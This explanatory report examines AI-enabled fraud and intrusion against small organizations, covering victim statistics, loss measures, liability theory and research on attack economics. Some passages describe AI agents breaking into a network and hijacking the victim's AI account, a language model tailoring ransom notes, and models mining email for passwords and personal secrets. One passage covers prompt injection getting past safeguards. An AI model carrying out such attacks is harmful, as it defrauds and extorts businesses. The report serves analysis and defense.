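# AI-enabled fraud and intrusion against small organizations: who is hit, who pays and who could prevent it

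## Why an organization's size matters when attacks become cheap

In AI-enabled fraud and intrusion, criminals use artificial intelligence to deceive people or break into their computers. The offenses are old. A criminal poses as a supplier and asks for payment, or steals a company's files and demands money for their return. AI makes these crimes cheaper to commit by reducing the human labor needed to write messages, search for weak points and adapt attack software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. It also reports growing evidence, from AI companies' own security analyses, that AI is used in real cyberattacks.

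Many of the possible victims are businesses, charities, schools and clinics where security is nobody's job. Here, a small organization has fewer than 50 staff and a micro organization fewer than 10. Some sources use much higher limits. The European Union's category of small and medium-sized enterprises covers those with fewer than 250 staff, which includes 99% of EU businesses, and some industry reports include firms with up to 1,000.

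### What a small organization has and lacks

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities in late 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Researchers asked to speak to the person most responsible for security. In micro businesses, this was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and that person held an IT job in only 3% of them. In businesses with 10 to 49 staff, it was most often an office manager. One micro-business owner had asked their grandchildren for advice but found it too in-depth.

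Many small organizations hire outside companies to provide the security help they lack. DSIT found that 44% of micro businesses and 64% of small businesses use an outside security provider, compared with 42% of large ones (250 staff or more), which may rely on their own specialists. The provider is often a managed service provider, a company that manages computers and user accounts for many client organizations, and it can monitor a client's network after the office has closed.

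Small firms now depend on the same cloud services, payment systems and remote-access tools as big ones, as CyberScoop observed in May 2026. They don't own this software, and they use it on the vendor's terms. Few users read such terms, which effectively exempt the vendor from almost all liability, according to *Improving Cybersecurity by Applying Consumer Protection Laws to Software*, published by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general.

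Small firms also have little money. JPMorganChase's *Small business snapshot* (2026) covers 2.1 million US firms that bank with Chase, each operating in one ZIP code and one industry. The median firm took in $125,200 in 2025 and held enough cash to keep up its usual payments for 17.6 days with no income. A chief information security officer, who runs security at a large company, earns $250,000 to $400,000 according to figures CyberScoop cites, or two to three times the median firm's revenue.

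### The attacks, and the ordinary defenses

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. In payment redirection fraud, also known as business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier, colleague or manager and persuades the business to pay into the wrong account. This fraud doesn't require a break-in. Either crime can start with a phishing message, which tricks its reader into opening a file or giving up a password.

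Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful to an attacker by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code on the user's phone. DSIT found that 43% of micro businesses and 90% of large ones had some requirement to use it.

Criminals can also enter through a software flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do things its makers never intended. The vendor can release a patch, a corrected piece of the program, but it protects only the customers who install it. Attackers can also learn from the published patch where the flaw was, so customers who are slow to install it may be worse off than before its release. Only 34% of all British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, compared with 73% of large businesses.

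Insecure settings may be a bigger weakness for small firms than software flaws, however. Seymour and Woods (2025), in *Calibrating Secure by Design With the Risks Faced by Small Businesses*, examined data on more than 90,000 US firms and found that flaws made up 15% of the security issues and that insecure settings were the more pressing problem. Both researchers work for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and security services, and they counted security issues rather than break-ins. Still, the finding supports making products secure by default, with protective settings switched on unless the customer turns them off.

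Attackers' newest tool is the AI agent, a model connected to tools so it can carry out a multi-step task with little human direction. Koch (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* that, unlike a chatbot, an agent can operate other software, keep a plan in memory and revise it after a failure, and act on real accounts and systems. An agent could read a firm's website, work out who pays the invoices and draft a message to that person.

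A model provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others, and a frontier lab is a provider whose models are among the most capable. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can check how people use it, and can refuse, limit or ban them. This provider-side monitoring doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and run them where the developer can't see. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

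### What cheaper attacks change

Spending little on security used to be a tolerable risk because there were far more vulnerable organizations than criminals had time to attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) attributes this to the cost and scarcity of skilled labor. Criminals attack when they expect to take more than the attack costs, and much of that cost was the skilled labor needed to pick the victim, tailor the attack to its systems and find a way through the network once inside. Few people have those skills, many who do can earn a good legal living in software, and the police catch some of the others.

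AI undermines the bet by reducing the labor each additional attack takes, which makes poorer victims worth attacking. It also lets attackers exploit flaws sooner, so a patching routine that was once fast enough becomes too slow.

When attackers and defenders both invest more, the attacker benefits if spending is low and the defender benefits if it is high, according to a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that Murphy and Stone draw on. An attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed, which is easy to find when the defender has hardly looked. But any fixed system has a finite number of holes, so a defender who searches hard enough could in principle close them all. A large software company may reach the level of spending that favors the defender, but a dental practice will not.

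This argument rests on economic reasoning, not a count of AI-driven attacks, and it applies to badly defended organizations of every size. Cheaper attacks also make more attacks on large companies worthwhile, and large companies have more to steal. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a ransomware gang prefers firms with 75 to 250 staff and revenue of $10 million to $50 million, so it would pass over most organizations with fewer than 50 staff. Smaller victims pay smaller ransoms, though they may be easier to break into and less likely to interest the police. In the British survey, larger businesses report more attacks.

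### Four routes to a small organization

The obvious route is a direct attack, in which a criminal deceives the organization's staff or breaks into its network. Koch argues that a firm no longer has to be a valuable target for this to happen, because an automated campaign can attack thousands of firms and still use a believable story for each.

The second route is through a supplier. A managed service provider has access to its clients' systems, so a criminal who breaks into the provider may reach every client, including those that made no mistake. Only 12% of micro and 22% of small businesses had formally reviewed the security risks of their immediate suppliers. Even a review may change little. At one medium-sized British firm, an employee pointed out that a new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, and the firm adopted it anyway.

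Defenders' use of AI to find flaws can also harm software users by giving them more work. Google used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed, but it did so before the faulty code was released, so users had nothing to do. When a flaw is found in software already in use, everyone who runs that software has to deal with it. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a 263% rise in flaws submitted to the public catalog between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, stopped scheduling prompt analysis of every entry. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and software that is critical or that the federal government uses. Much of the rise came before AI could find flaws in bulk, but the flaws AI finds go into the same queue.

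The last route is the organization's own use of AI. An organization that uses someone else's model in its work is called a deployer. An agent with access to email and the accounts may pay a false invoice or send out a confidential file because its instructions were too loose. An attacker may also hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* described in late 2025, sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. About 21% of British businesses had adopted AI tools by then. Among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had some security practice in place to manage its risks.

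### Three measures of harm

"Small firms are hit hardest" can mean three things. Incidence is the share of organizations of a given size that suffer an attack or a harm in a year. Absolute loss is the money an incident costs. Relative loss is that amount as a share of the victim's yearly revenue.

Absolute and relative loss can differ widely, as the JPMorganChase medians illustrate. If a firm with the median revenue of $125,200 spends roughly what it earns, it spends about $343 a day, and the median reserve of 17.6 days comes to about $6,000. This estimate is rough because the two medians need not belong to the same firm. A $6,000 fraud costs this firm 4.8% of a year's revenue and empties its reserve. A company with revenue of $50 million that loses $60,000 loses ten times as much money, but only 0.12% of its revenue. Large firms can therefore have higher incidence and larger absolute losses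 while small firms have larger relative losses.

Organizations also differ in their ability to recover, which depends on reserves, backups and insurance. Only 8% of micro businesses have a policy specifically for cyber risks, compared with 32% of large ones, although more have some cover within a general policy. Koch cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 57% of small and medium-sized firms thought a cybersecurity problem would likely put them out of business. This figure measures expectations rather than actual closures.

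### The safety burden and the least-cost avoider

The safety burden is the work and expense of preventing a harm, plus the losses when prevention fails. A vendor that issues a patch but leaves customers to install it has passed some of the work to them, and if its contract also disclaims liability, it has passed on the losses too.

One theory of liability would place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) gave an early version of it. Suppose a hedge trimmer can cut its user. The manufacturer can fit a guard at the factory for a few dollars, or each buyer can take great care on every use for years. If the guard is cheaper, the manufacturer is the least-cost avoider, and making it pay for injuries gives it a reason to fit guards.

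*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) states exactly when the concept of a least-cost avoider applies. Let *x* and *y* be what two parties spend on care, and *l(x, y)* the expected loss from accidents. The best outcome for society minimizes *l(x, y) + x + y*, and the concept applies when one party spends something and the other spends nothing at that minimum. Computer crime often does not meet this condition. When a bank's warning and a bookkeeper's phone call to the supplier each stop some frauds that the other would miss, both parties should take care.

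Liability can also fail where the condition holds. If neither party knows what precautions cost the other, neither can tell which of them a court would hold responsible. Each also benefits from the other's caution, so both take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that regulation works better, because a regulator can fine a party for omitting a precaution whether or not an accident follows. They assume an ideal regulator and leave aside the danger that industry captures it.

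Some philosophers of law reject the economic approach altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the corrective-justice view, on which liability depends on what this defendant did to this plaintiff, and a stranger who could easily have helped had no duty to do so. An AI provider whose model a criminal misuses might then be the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and still owe the victim nothing. Its ability to prevent the harm does not by itself mean that it wronged anyone.

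Three questions apply to each of the nine cases below: who is hit, who pays, and who could have prevented the harm most cheaply? The cases were chosen for variety and together cover all four routes. The first two test the claim that criminals now favor small firms, one by comparing two large data sets and the other through an experiment on the cost of attacking different victims. The next four trace where the burden falls in a payment fraud, an attack on IT suppliers, the repair of flaws that AI found, and a small firm's contract for an AI agent. The last three test one remedy each: safer default settings, monitoring by AI providers, and legal liability.

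## Two data sets on which firms are attacked: the UK government survey and Verizon's breach report

The claim that criminals favor small firms often rests on statistics about victims. In the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, the US telecoms company, small and medium-sized businesses made up about 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew. Verizon describes small organizations as disproportionately affected by ransomware. Trade press articles went further, such as Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*.

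In the British government's survey, by contrast, larger firms were more likely to report an attack. The two findings are compatible because Verizon's figure is a share of victims, while the British figures are shares of all firms of each size. A count of British businesses by size is enough to convert the British figures into shares of victims.

### How often firms of each size report an attack

The British survey is the better guide to how common attacks are because it used a random sample. The polling company Ipsos, working for DSIT and the Home Office, interviewed respondents by telephone or online between August and December 2025. The sample included 1,154 micro, 507 small, 296 medium (50 to 249 staff) and 155 large businesses. Ipsos weighted the answers by size, sector and region to match the business population. The survey excluded sole traders and businesses with no computers or online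 presence.

In the previous 12 months, 42% of micro businesses had noticed at least one breach or attack, compared with 46% of small, 65% of medium and 69% of large businesses. Among charities, the share also rose with income, from 22% of those with less than £100,000 a year to 57% of those with £500,000 or more. The figure for large businesses has a margin of error of about seven percentage points because the sample is small, but it is 27 points higher than the figure for micro businesses.

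This count of attacks includes phishing emails that somebody deleted, and 51% of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. DSIT therefore also gives figures for cyber crime, a narrower category based on the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the Home Office's rules for counting offenses. By this measure, 17% of micro, 24% of small, 41% of medium and 48% of large businesses were victims. Large businesses were 1.6 times as likely as micro businesses to report an attack, but 2.8 times as likely to report a crime. Most of the crimes were still phishing, and only 3% of all businesses had suffered any other kind.

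The gap is wider for some attacks that can do more damage. Criminals had impersonated 47% of large businesses, or their staff, in emails or online, compared with 12% of businesses overall. They had targeted 7% of large businesses and 3% of medium ones with ransomware, compared with 1% of businesses overall. The 7% is only about 11 of the 155 large firms surveyed, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 3%.

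### Where Verizon's cases come from

Verizon starts with incidents and works back to the victims. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurance brokers, supply anonymized cases. Verizon adds its own investigations, publicly disclosed incidents and data it collects in bulk on ransomware gangs' activity. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorized person definitely obtained data, so a deleted phishing email would not count.

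Verizon counts firms with up to 1,000 employees as small and medium-sized. That includes many firms that DSIT counts as large, so the 96% alone is no guide to what happens to firms with fewer than 50 staff.

A bigger difficulty is that Verizon usually doesn't know the victim's size. Of the 22,625 breaches in its data, 7,153 hit small or medium-sized organizations, 466 hit larger ones, and 15,006, about two-thirds, hit organizations of unknown size. Small and medium-sized organizations therefore account for 94% of the breaches where the victim's size is known. Their share of all breaches could be anywhere from 32%, if every victim of unknown size was large, to 98%, if every one was small or medium-sized.

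Breaches where the victim's size is unknown probably differ from those where it is known. Verizon had the victim's size for 85% of breaches in wholesale trade but only 7% in public administration. All the breaches known to involve small firms were by outsiders seeking money, whereas in the whole data set about 8% of breaches were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, and 13% had espionage as a motive. Small firms surely make such mistakes too, so a more likely explanation is that Verizon tends to learn a victim's size when the case comes from its ransomware data. If so, the small-firm sample consists largely of firms that ransomware gangs attacked.

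Those gangs' lists of victims are unreliable. The gangs publish names to put pressure on victims and to advertise their own services, and Verizon found that they recycle old breaches, repost other criminals' breaches and invent some. Verizon compared the published victims with payments into the gangs' cryptocurrency wallets and found that, in the median gang, about 9% of the named victims had paid. It suspects that a significant share of the entries are fabricated. The lists may also omit victims who pay quickly.

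Verizon acknowledges these limits, calling its data a sample of convenience and accepting that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many examples are available. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat ransomware's 48% share of breaches as a 48% chance of suffering it. The same caution applies to the 96% figure.

### From shares of victims to risk per firm

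Nearly all firms are small, so most victims will be small too unless criminals avoid them almost completely. The payments website Merchant Savvy reproduces counts of British private-sector businesses for the start of 2025. Multiplying the number of firms in each size band by the incidence DSIT reports for that band gives an estimate of how many had a breach or attack.

| Size (staff) | Firms | Share of firms | Incidence | Estimated victims | Share of victims |
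|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9) | 1,150,875 | 81.2% | 42% | 483,000 | 78.6% |
| Small (10–49) | 220,085 | 15.5% | 46% | 101,000 | 16.5% |
| Medium (50–249) | 38,435 | 2.7% | 65% | 25,000 | 4.1% |
| Large (250+) | 8,335 | 0.6% | 69% | 5,800 | 0.9% |

The estimates add up to about 615,000 victims, close to DSIT's own figure of 612,000. Firms with fewer than 50 staff make up 95% of them, although each such firm was less likely to report an attack than a larger one. The 95% figure is easy to misread as showing that small businesses run the greater risk.

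Ransomware allows a closer comparison with Verizon. If it targeted 1% of all British employers and 7% of large businesses, there were about 14,200 victims, of which about 580 were large. The other 96% had fewer than 250 staff, and Verizon reports the same share for firms of up to 1,000. The exact match is luck, since rounding in the survey's percentages alone would allow anything from 91% to 97%. But smaller firms can make up 96% of victims even in a country where large firms are about seven times as likely as the rest to be targeted.

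The general rule is short. Let *s* be the share of all firms that are small and *v* the share of victims that are small. The risk to a small firm, relative to the risk to a large one, is then

(*v* / *s*) ÷ ((1 − *v*) / (1 − *s*)).

When *v* equals *s*, the result is 1 and size makes no difference. In Britain 99.4% of employers have fewer than 250 staff, so *s* = 0.994. With *v* = 0.96, the result is about 0.14, which means smaller firms run roughly one-seventh the risk of larger ones. Verizon's cut-off of 1,000 staff would make *s* higher and the relative risk lower. For the two risks to be equal at *v* = 0.96, one firm in 25 would have to be large, but only about one in 170 British employers has 250 or more staff.

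The comparison is rough because it applies British firm counts to Verizon's worldwide cases and some victims' sizes are missing, but the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures. If attackers ignored size in an economy with Britain's mix of firm sizes, more than 99% of victims would be small or medium-sized by Verizon's definition. A share of 96% is therefore evidence that larger firms are overrepresented among the victims.

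Large firms have the higher incidence in the survey, but this is weaker evidence that criminals prefer them. The average large British business has about 1,350 employees, while the average micro business has fewer than four. The survey counts a firm as a victim if a single employee receives one fraudulent email, so a criminal who emailed workers at random would reach a far larger share of large firms than of small ones.

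### What the losses amount to

Most incidents cost very little. DSIT asked firms what their most disruptive breach or attack had cost them, and the median answer was £0, or £30 for medium and large businesses. The costliest 5% of cases cost at least £4,000 for micro and small businesses and at least £10,000 for medium and large ones. These figures cover only firms that had noticed a breach or attack. Of all micro and small businesses, about 2% (about 29,000 firms) had an incident costing £4,000 or more. Of all medium and large businesses, about 3% (about 1,500 firms) had one costing £10,000 or more.

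Relative loss reverses the ranking. The same official counts include total turnover, from which the average turnover of a firm in each band follows.

| Size | Average turnover | 95th-percentile loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | £609,000 | £4,000 | 0.66% |
| Small | £3.5 million | £4,000 | 0.11% |
| Medium | £24.7 million | £10,000 | 0.04% |
| Large | £323 million | £10,000 | 0.003% |

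The micro business loses less than half as much as the medium one in pounds, but about 16 times as much as a share of turnover. For a large business with average turnover, the same 0.66% would be £2.1 million. The 0.66% understates the burden on the smallest firms, because a few micro businesses with high turnover raise the average. For a café that takes £150,000 a year, a £4,000 loss is 2.7% of revenue.

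However, the calculation may overstate the 16-fold difference, because DSIT pools micro with small businesses and medium with large ones. The 95th percentile may be below £4,000 for micro businesses alone and above £10,000 for large businesses alone. The split within the pools would have to be very uneven to cancel the difference.

Insurance records give a better view of serious losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* draws on 69,683 US claims, supplied by a group of insurers, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. It defines small and medium-sized firms as those with revenue below $25 million. Their median loss was about $38,000, compared with $96,000 for firms with revenue of $25 million to $250 million and $283,000 for larger ones. Among the small and medium-sized firms, losses reached 3% of revenue in the worst tenth of cases and more than 7% in the worst 2.5%. In both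 groups of larger firms, losses stayed below 2% of revenue even in the worst 2.5% of cases.

The 7% figure heads Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026), an infographic for small firms, but it applies to one case in 40 among insured firms that made a claim with a recorded loss. Verizon's median is $38,000 while DSIT's is zero because Verizon excluded claims where the loss was smaller than the deductible, the part that the customer bears. DSIT asked about every incident, including ignored emails, while insurers hear mainly about costly ones.

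In other respects the insurance figures are too low. They leave out damage to reputation, costs the policy didn't cover and losses above the policy's limit. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the firm Cyberwrite compared 26 documented incidents with Verizon's claims figures and found full losses many times higher. Several of the small firms in its cases closed permanently. Cyberwrite chose major incidents, and it sells risk estimates to insurers and recommends that they base coverage on the full loss, so its multiples shouldn't be applied to ordinary incidents. Its cases do show that the worst outcomes for a small firm can be worse than anything an insurance claim records.

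A small firm may also be less able to stop an attack once it has begun. Sophos, which sells security products, reported in 2026 that 34% of firms with 100 to 250 staff had stopped an attack in time, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. The difference is modest. Firms with fewer than 50 staff may do worse, since fewer of them have anybody watching the network, but the comparison only covers firms with at least 100.

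### What the data miss

DSIT cautions that smaller businesses may notice fewer attacks, which is the most serious objection to its ranking. A micro business owner may have no monitoring software and no reason to look for an intruder, while a large firm's security staff can count attempts that no other employee saw.

Poor detection probably exaggerates the gap between large and small firms, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. If large businesses noticed every attack and micro businesses were really attacked just as often, 39% of the attacked micro businesses must have noticed nothing all year. That is conceivable, because a blocked email counts as an attack. For cyber crime, 65% of the micro-business victims must have been unaware of it, which is harder to believe. For ransomware it would be six in seven, yet a firm whose files no longer open will know that something has happened.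 However, DSIT's ransomware question also covers devices that criminals only targeted, so large firms may be reporting some attempts that their software stopped.

The UK survey also misses firms that have closed. If cyberattacks put one in a thousand micro and small businesses out of business each year, about 1,400 British firms would close and Ipsos could not interview them. Including them would raise the incidence for small firms by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to affect the comparison with large firms. It would change the loss figures much more, because the survey would have left out every total loss.

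The survey also misses rare disasters among large firms. DSIT acknowledges that very costly incidents are hard to measure in a survey of this size. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Verizon. A random sample with 155 large businesses will almost always miss such a case. The disruption affected about 5,000 other organizations. A parts supplier that lost a month's orders would rightly tell Ipsos that nobody had attacked it, so the survey would not record the disruption or the loss.

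New reporting laws may fill some of these gaps, though less so for the smallest firms. Since May 2025, Australia has required organizations to tell the government when they pay a ransom. Except for operators of critical infrastructure, organizations are covered only if their turnover is at least 3 million Australian dollars, which would exclude most micro businesses.

### Whether AI had a part in the attacks

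None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. In DSIT's longer interviews, most organizations were not aware of AI being used in attacks on them, but they assumed that criminals were using it, for instance to write phishing emails with fewer mistakes.

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, surveyed 662 small US firms. Of these, 81% reported a breach, and about 41% of the victims, or roughly 220 firms, named AI as a cause. The 81% is far higher than the rates in the British survey, where 42% of micro and 46% of small businesses reported any attack, including failed ones. American firms may suffer more breaches, but a difference this large suggests that the two surveys reached different kinds of firm or used the word "breach" differently. Firms that have had a breach also have more reason to answer a questionnaire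 about breaches.

The 41% is best read as a measure of what victims believe. A victim sees the message or the damage to its files, and neither usually shows how the criminal produced it. A fluent email may come from a language model or from a person who writes well. If the criminal used a model to choose the firm, the firm's computers would have no record of that. A cloned voice or an unusually fast intrusion is a better clue, but to examine it a firm needs a recording or detailed logs, and often a specialist.

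It is also hard for a victim to tell whether AI helped to write malicious software found on its network. Verizon found that most of the malicious software criminals developed with AI used well-known techniques. In the median case, 55 known programs already performed the same function, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

AI caused a loss only if the attack would not have happened, or would have failed, without it. Even proof that the criminal used AI does not establish this. For example, a gang that has sent false invoices for ten years may now draft them with a chatbot and reach the same victims. Victims cannot observe what would have happened without AI, so their answers to a survey question about causes would be guesses.

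IBM (2026) gives a lower estimate, that AI enabled about one in four malicious breaches. The estimate comes from IBM-sponsored research by the Ponemon Institute on 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. It is a single share for all of these organizations, so it cannot show whether AI matters more in attacks on small firms. It also cannot show whether AI made breaches more common, because every organization in the study had already suffered one.

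The share of small firms reporting a breach or attack is not rising in the British survey, which is indirect evidence against the idea that AI is already turning criminals toward them. Among all businesses, the share fell from 50% in 2023/2024 to 43% a year later, mainly because of a decline among micro and small businesses, and it has stayed there. Over the two years to 2025/2026, phishing among small businesses fell from 49% to 40%, and ransomware among micro businesses fell from 3% to 1%. Part of the fall might be because phishing is better written and more of it goes unrecognized, but that could hardly explain the decline in ransomware.

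The insurer Chubb reports the opposite for Europe and the UK. Among customers with revenues below $100 million, the number of cyber claims per 100 policies rose by 86% between 2024 and 2025, and Chubb suggests that criminals are increasingly targeting such firms. Its customers are not a random sample, and many are far larger than a micro business. The rate could also have risen because Chubb took on riskier customers or because firms became more willing to claim. The random-sample survey deserves more weight as evidence of how often firms are attacked, but because most of the attacks it records are phishing, a rise confined to costly attacks could show up in claims long before it changed the survey's results.

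Both main data sets also end in 2025. Verizon notes that by the time it published its report in May 2026, AI had become still better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The report's figures don't reflect those advances.

Measuring the share of attacks that use AI, by firm size, would require combining records from model providers and the firms attacked. A provider can see a request to write a fraudulent email, but usually can't see which firm received the email or how many people work there. The firm has the email and knows its own size, but can't see the request.

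## An experiment on which victims are worth attacking

Comparing what an attack costs with what it earns is another way to judge whether AI will turn criminals toward small firms. Criminals who attack for money have had to choose between sending one generic attack to millions of people, making a little from each success, and spending months studying a single bank. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models remove the need to choose, because a model can study every victim individually.

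### The arithmetic of an attack

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, reduce the criminal's decision to one line:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing the attack.

Preparation means finding a flaw in a program and working out how to use it. An expert first has to understand the program, which takes about the same effort however many users it has. Popular programs are better tested and therefore harder to attack, but attacking one with 10 million users takes far less than a thousand times the effort of attacking one with 10,000. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software. Honest researchers have too, because large companies pay for reports of flaws, while small projects often have nobody to receive them. As a result, little-used programs are likely to contain many easily found flaws that nobody has looked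 for.

The same reasoning explains why criminals treat their victims alike after a break-in. Criminals who use ransomware make the same demand of everyone because nearly everyone wants their files back. A criminal could often earn more by learning what a particular victim would pay most to keep private, but reading thousands of victims' files by hand would cost more than it brought in.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 small firms use the same appointment-booking program. A criminal who can get in through it expects one firm in 50 to pay $2,000 and the others nothing, so the average take is $40 per firm, or $20,000 in total. A specialist would charge $30,000 to prepare the attack. AI might lower that cost, or it might read each firm's files and tailor the demand so that twice as many firms pay.

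| | Profit per firm | Income from 500 firms | Preparation | Value to the criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $40 | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| AI prepares the attack | $40 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| AI tailors the demand | $80 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| AI does both | $80 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |

Either change alone makes the 500 firms worth attacking, although nothing about the firms has changed. At $40 per firm, the criminal used to need a program with more than 750 users to make money, but with preparation at $5,000, 125 users are enough.

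A criminal with time for only one attack would still choose a program used by 500,000 firms, which would bring in $20 million at the same rate. The booking program becomes a likely target if the popular one is too well defended, or if AI lets the criminal prepare many attacks at once. Carlini and colleagues expect models to find thousands of easy flaws in products with thousands of users. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same case about niche web services and barely maintained components, which it calls a "vast, previously uneconomical attack surface."

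### What the models found in 2025

To test whether AI could raise the profit per victim, Carlini and colleagues used a public collection of half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. They compared language models with the older software that companies use to spot confidential data. The older software found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct.

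The better result cost more, at $60 to $100 for processing all the emails with the cheapest suitable models, compared with $1.50 for the older software. The team estimated that a criminal would recover the difference if passwords were worth more than $0.40 each. People emailed passwords more freely in Enron's day, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than the number of passwords found.

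The older tools also worked badly in some languages. When the team translated a sample of the documents, those tools found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of the number they found in English. The language model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. Language models therefore remove some of the protection from criminals' tools that a firm has had if it keeps its records in Bengali.

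Models could also find secrets that the older software could not recognize. The team gave a model all of one employee's emails and asked it to describe the people he wrote to. It correctly identified that he was having an affair with a colleague, which no single keyword would have revealed. Only the most capable model tested could do this reliably, and running it on all 150 employees' emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per person. At that price, a criminal would pay about $100 to $200 to have a model read the mail of a five-person firm.

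To estimate the cost of preparing an attack, the team studied browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a web browser. They picked 200 with fewer than 1,000 users each and had a model read the code. The model reported possible flaws in 54, of which the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension and about $14 per confirmed flaw. These figures exclude the researchers' own time, which a criminal would also have had to spend.

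Carlini and colleagues concluded that this was still too expensive to attract criminals. Companies with millions of users pay honest researchers an average of $501 for a flaw of the same general type, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users is worth far less. The team stressed that the test was a demonstration, not a rigorous study.

The researchers reported every flaw to the developer's contact address. One developer replied and fixed the problem, and none of the others answered. Developers are best placed to prevent such attacks. They can repair an extension far more easily than its users can protect themselves, since most users have no way of knowing that the flaw exists. But the developer of a little-used program has little reason to act, because they may earn nothing from it and may have stopped maintaining it.

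### What has changed since May 2025

Several of the limits the team reported no longer hold. Their models could describe a flaw but not build a working attack to prove it, and were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report*. OpenAI has added safeguards to stop the model from building advanced attacks, so a criminal can't get that ability just by subscribing. In 2025 the team also had to choose extensions small enough for a model to read in one go, but agents now search all of a company's code.

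Price was the other limit. Carlini and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Another fall in that range would cut the $270 bill to between $30 and $0.30.

A later figure comes from *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a prototype built at New York University. Once a computer is infected, a language model takes over, decides which files matter and writes a ransom note tailored to the victim. A complete run costs about $0.70 at commercial prices. The researchers used open-weight models, so they did not have to get past a provider's checks. They expect gangs to use such tools on "lower-value targets that were previously uneconomical."

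At $0.70, having the model decide what to do with each victim is almost free. However, that figure does not cover the whole attack. The team assumed that the criminal had already infected the computer, and they left out negotiation and payment.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, September 2026) describes a real attack handled by Unit 42, the team at the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates break-ins. An attacker used several AI agents at once to break into a company's network and then demanded money. The intrusion took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human specialists would have needed about two weeks. The attacker used no previously unknown flaw and no exceptional skill. The agents also left the victim an 80-page report on its security weaknesses.

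Early accounts called this a ransomware attack. Unit 42 corrected its text the next day to call it an intrusion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, notes that the only change in the main text was from "ransomware" to "ransom." The difference matters for the victim because ransomware would also have locked its systems.

If a human crew would have needed two weeks, the agents were at least 8 times as fast, counting 80 working hours, and perhaps more than 30 times as fast, counting all 336 hours. The two weeks is an estimate, since no human crew attacked the same network for comparison. Unit 42 doesn't report what the attacker spent, so we can't tell whether the faster attack was also cheaper. The victim paid for part of it, because the attacker took over the company's account with an AI service and ran later work on it.

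According to Unit 42, the human attacker still set the objectives and made the important decisions, and the agents carried them out. The victim was larger than a café or dental practice, with its own software developers' systems and its own AI service, so the case is better evidence that AI speeds up attacks on larger companies than that it makes attacks on small ones practical.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports several other campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard tools. Attackers no longer have to build the agents themselves, since they can use frameworks such as ARTEX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group describes in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

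### An estimate for mid-sized firms

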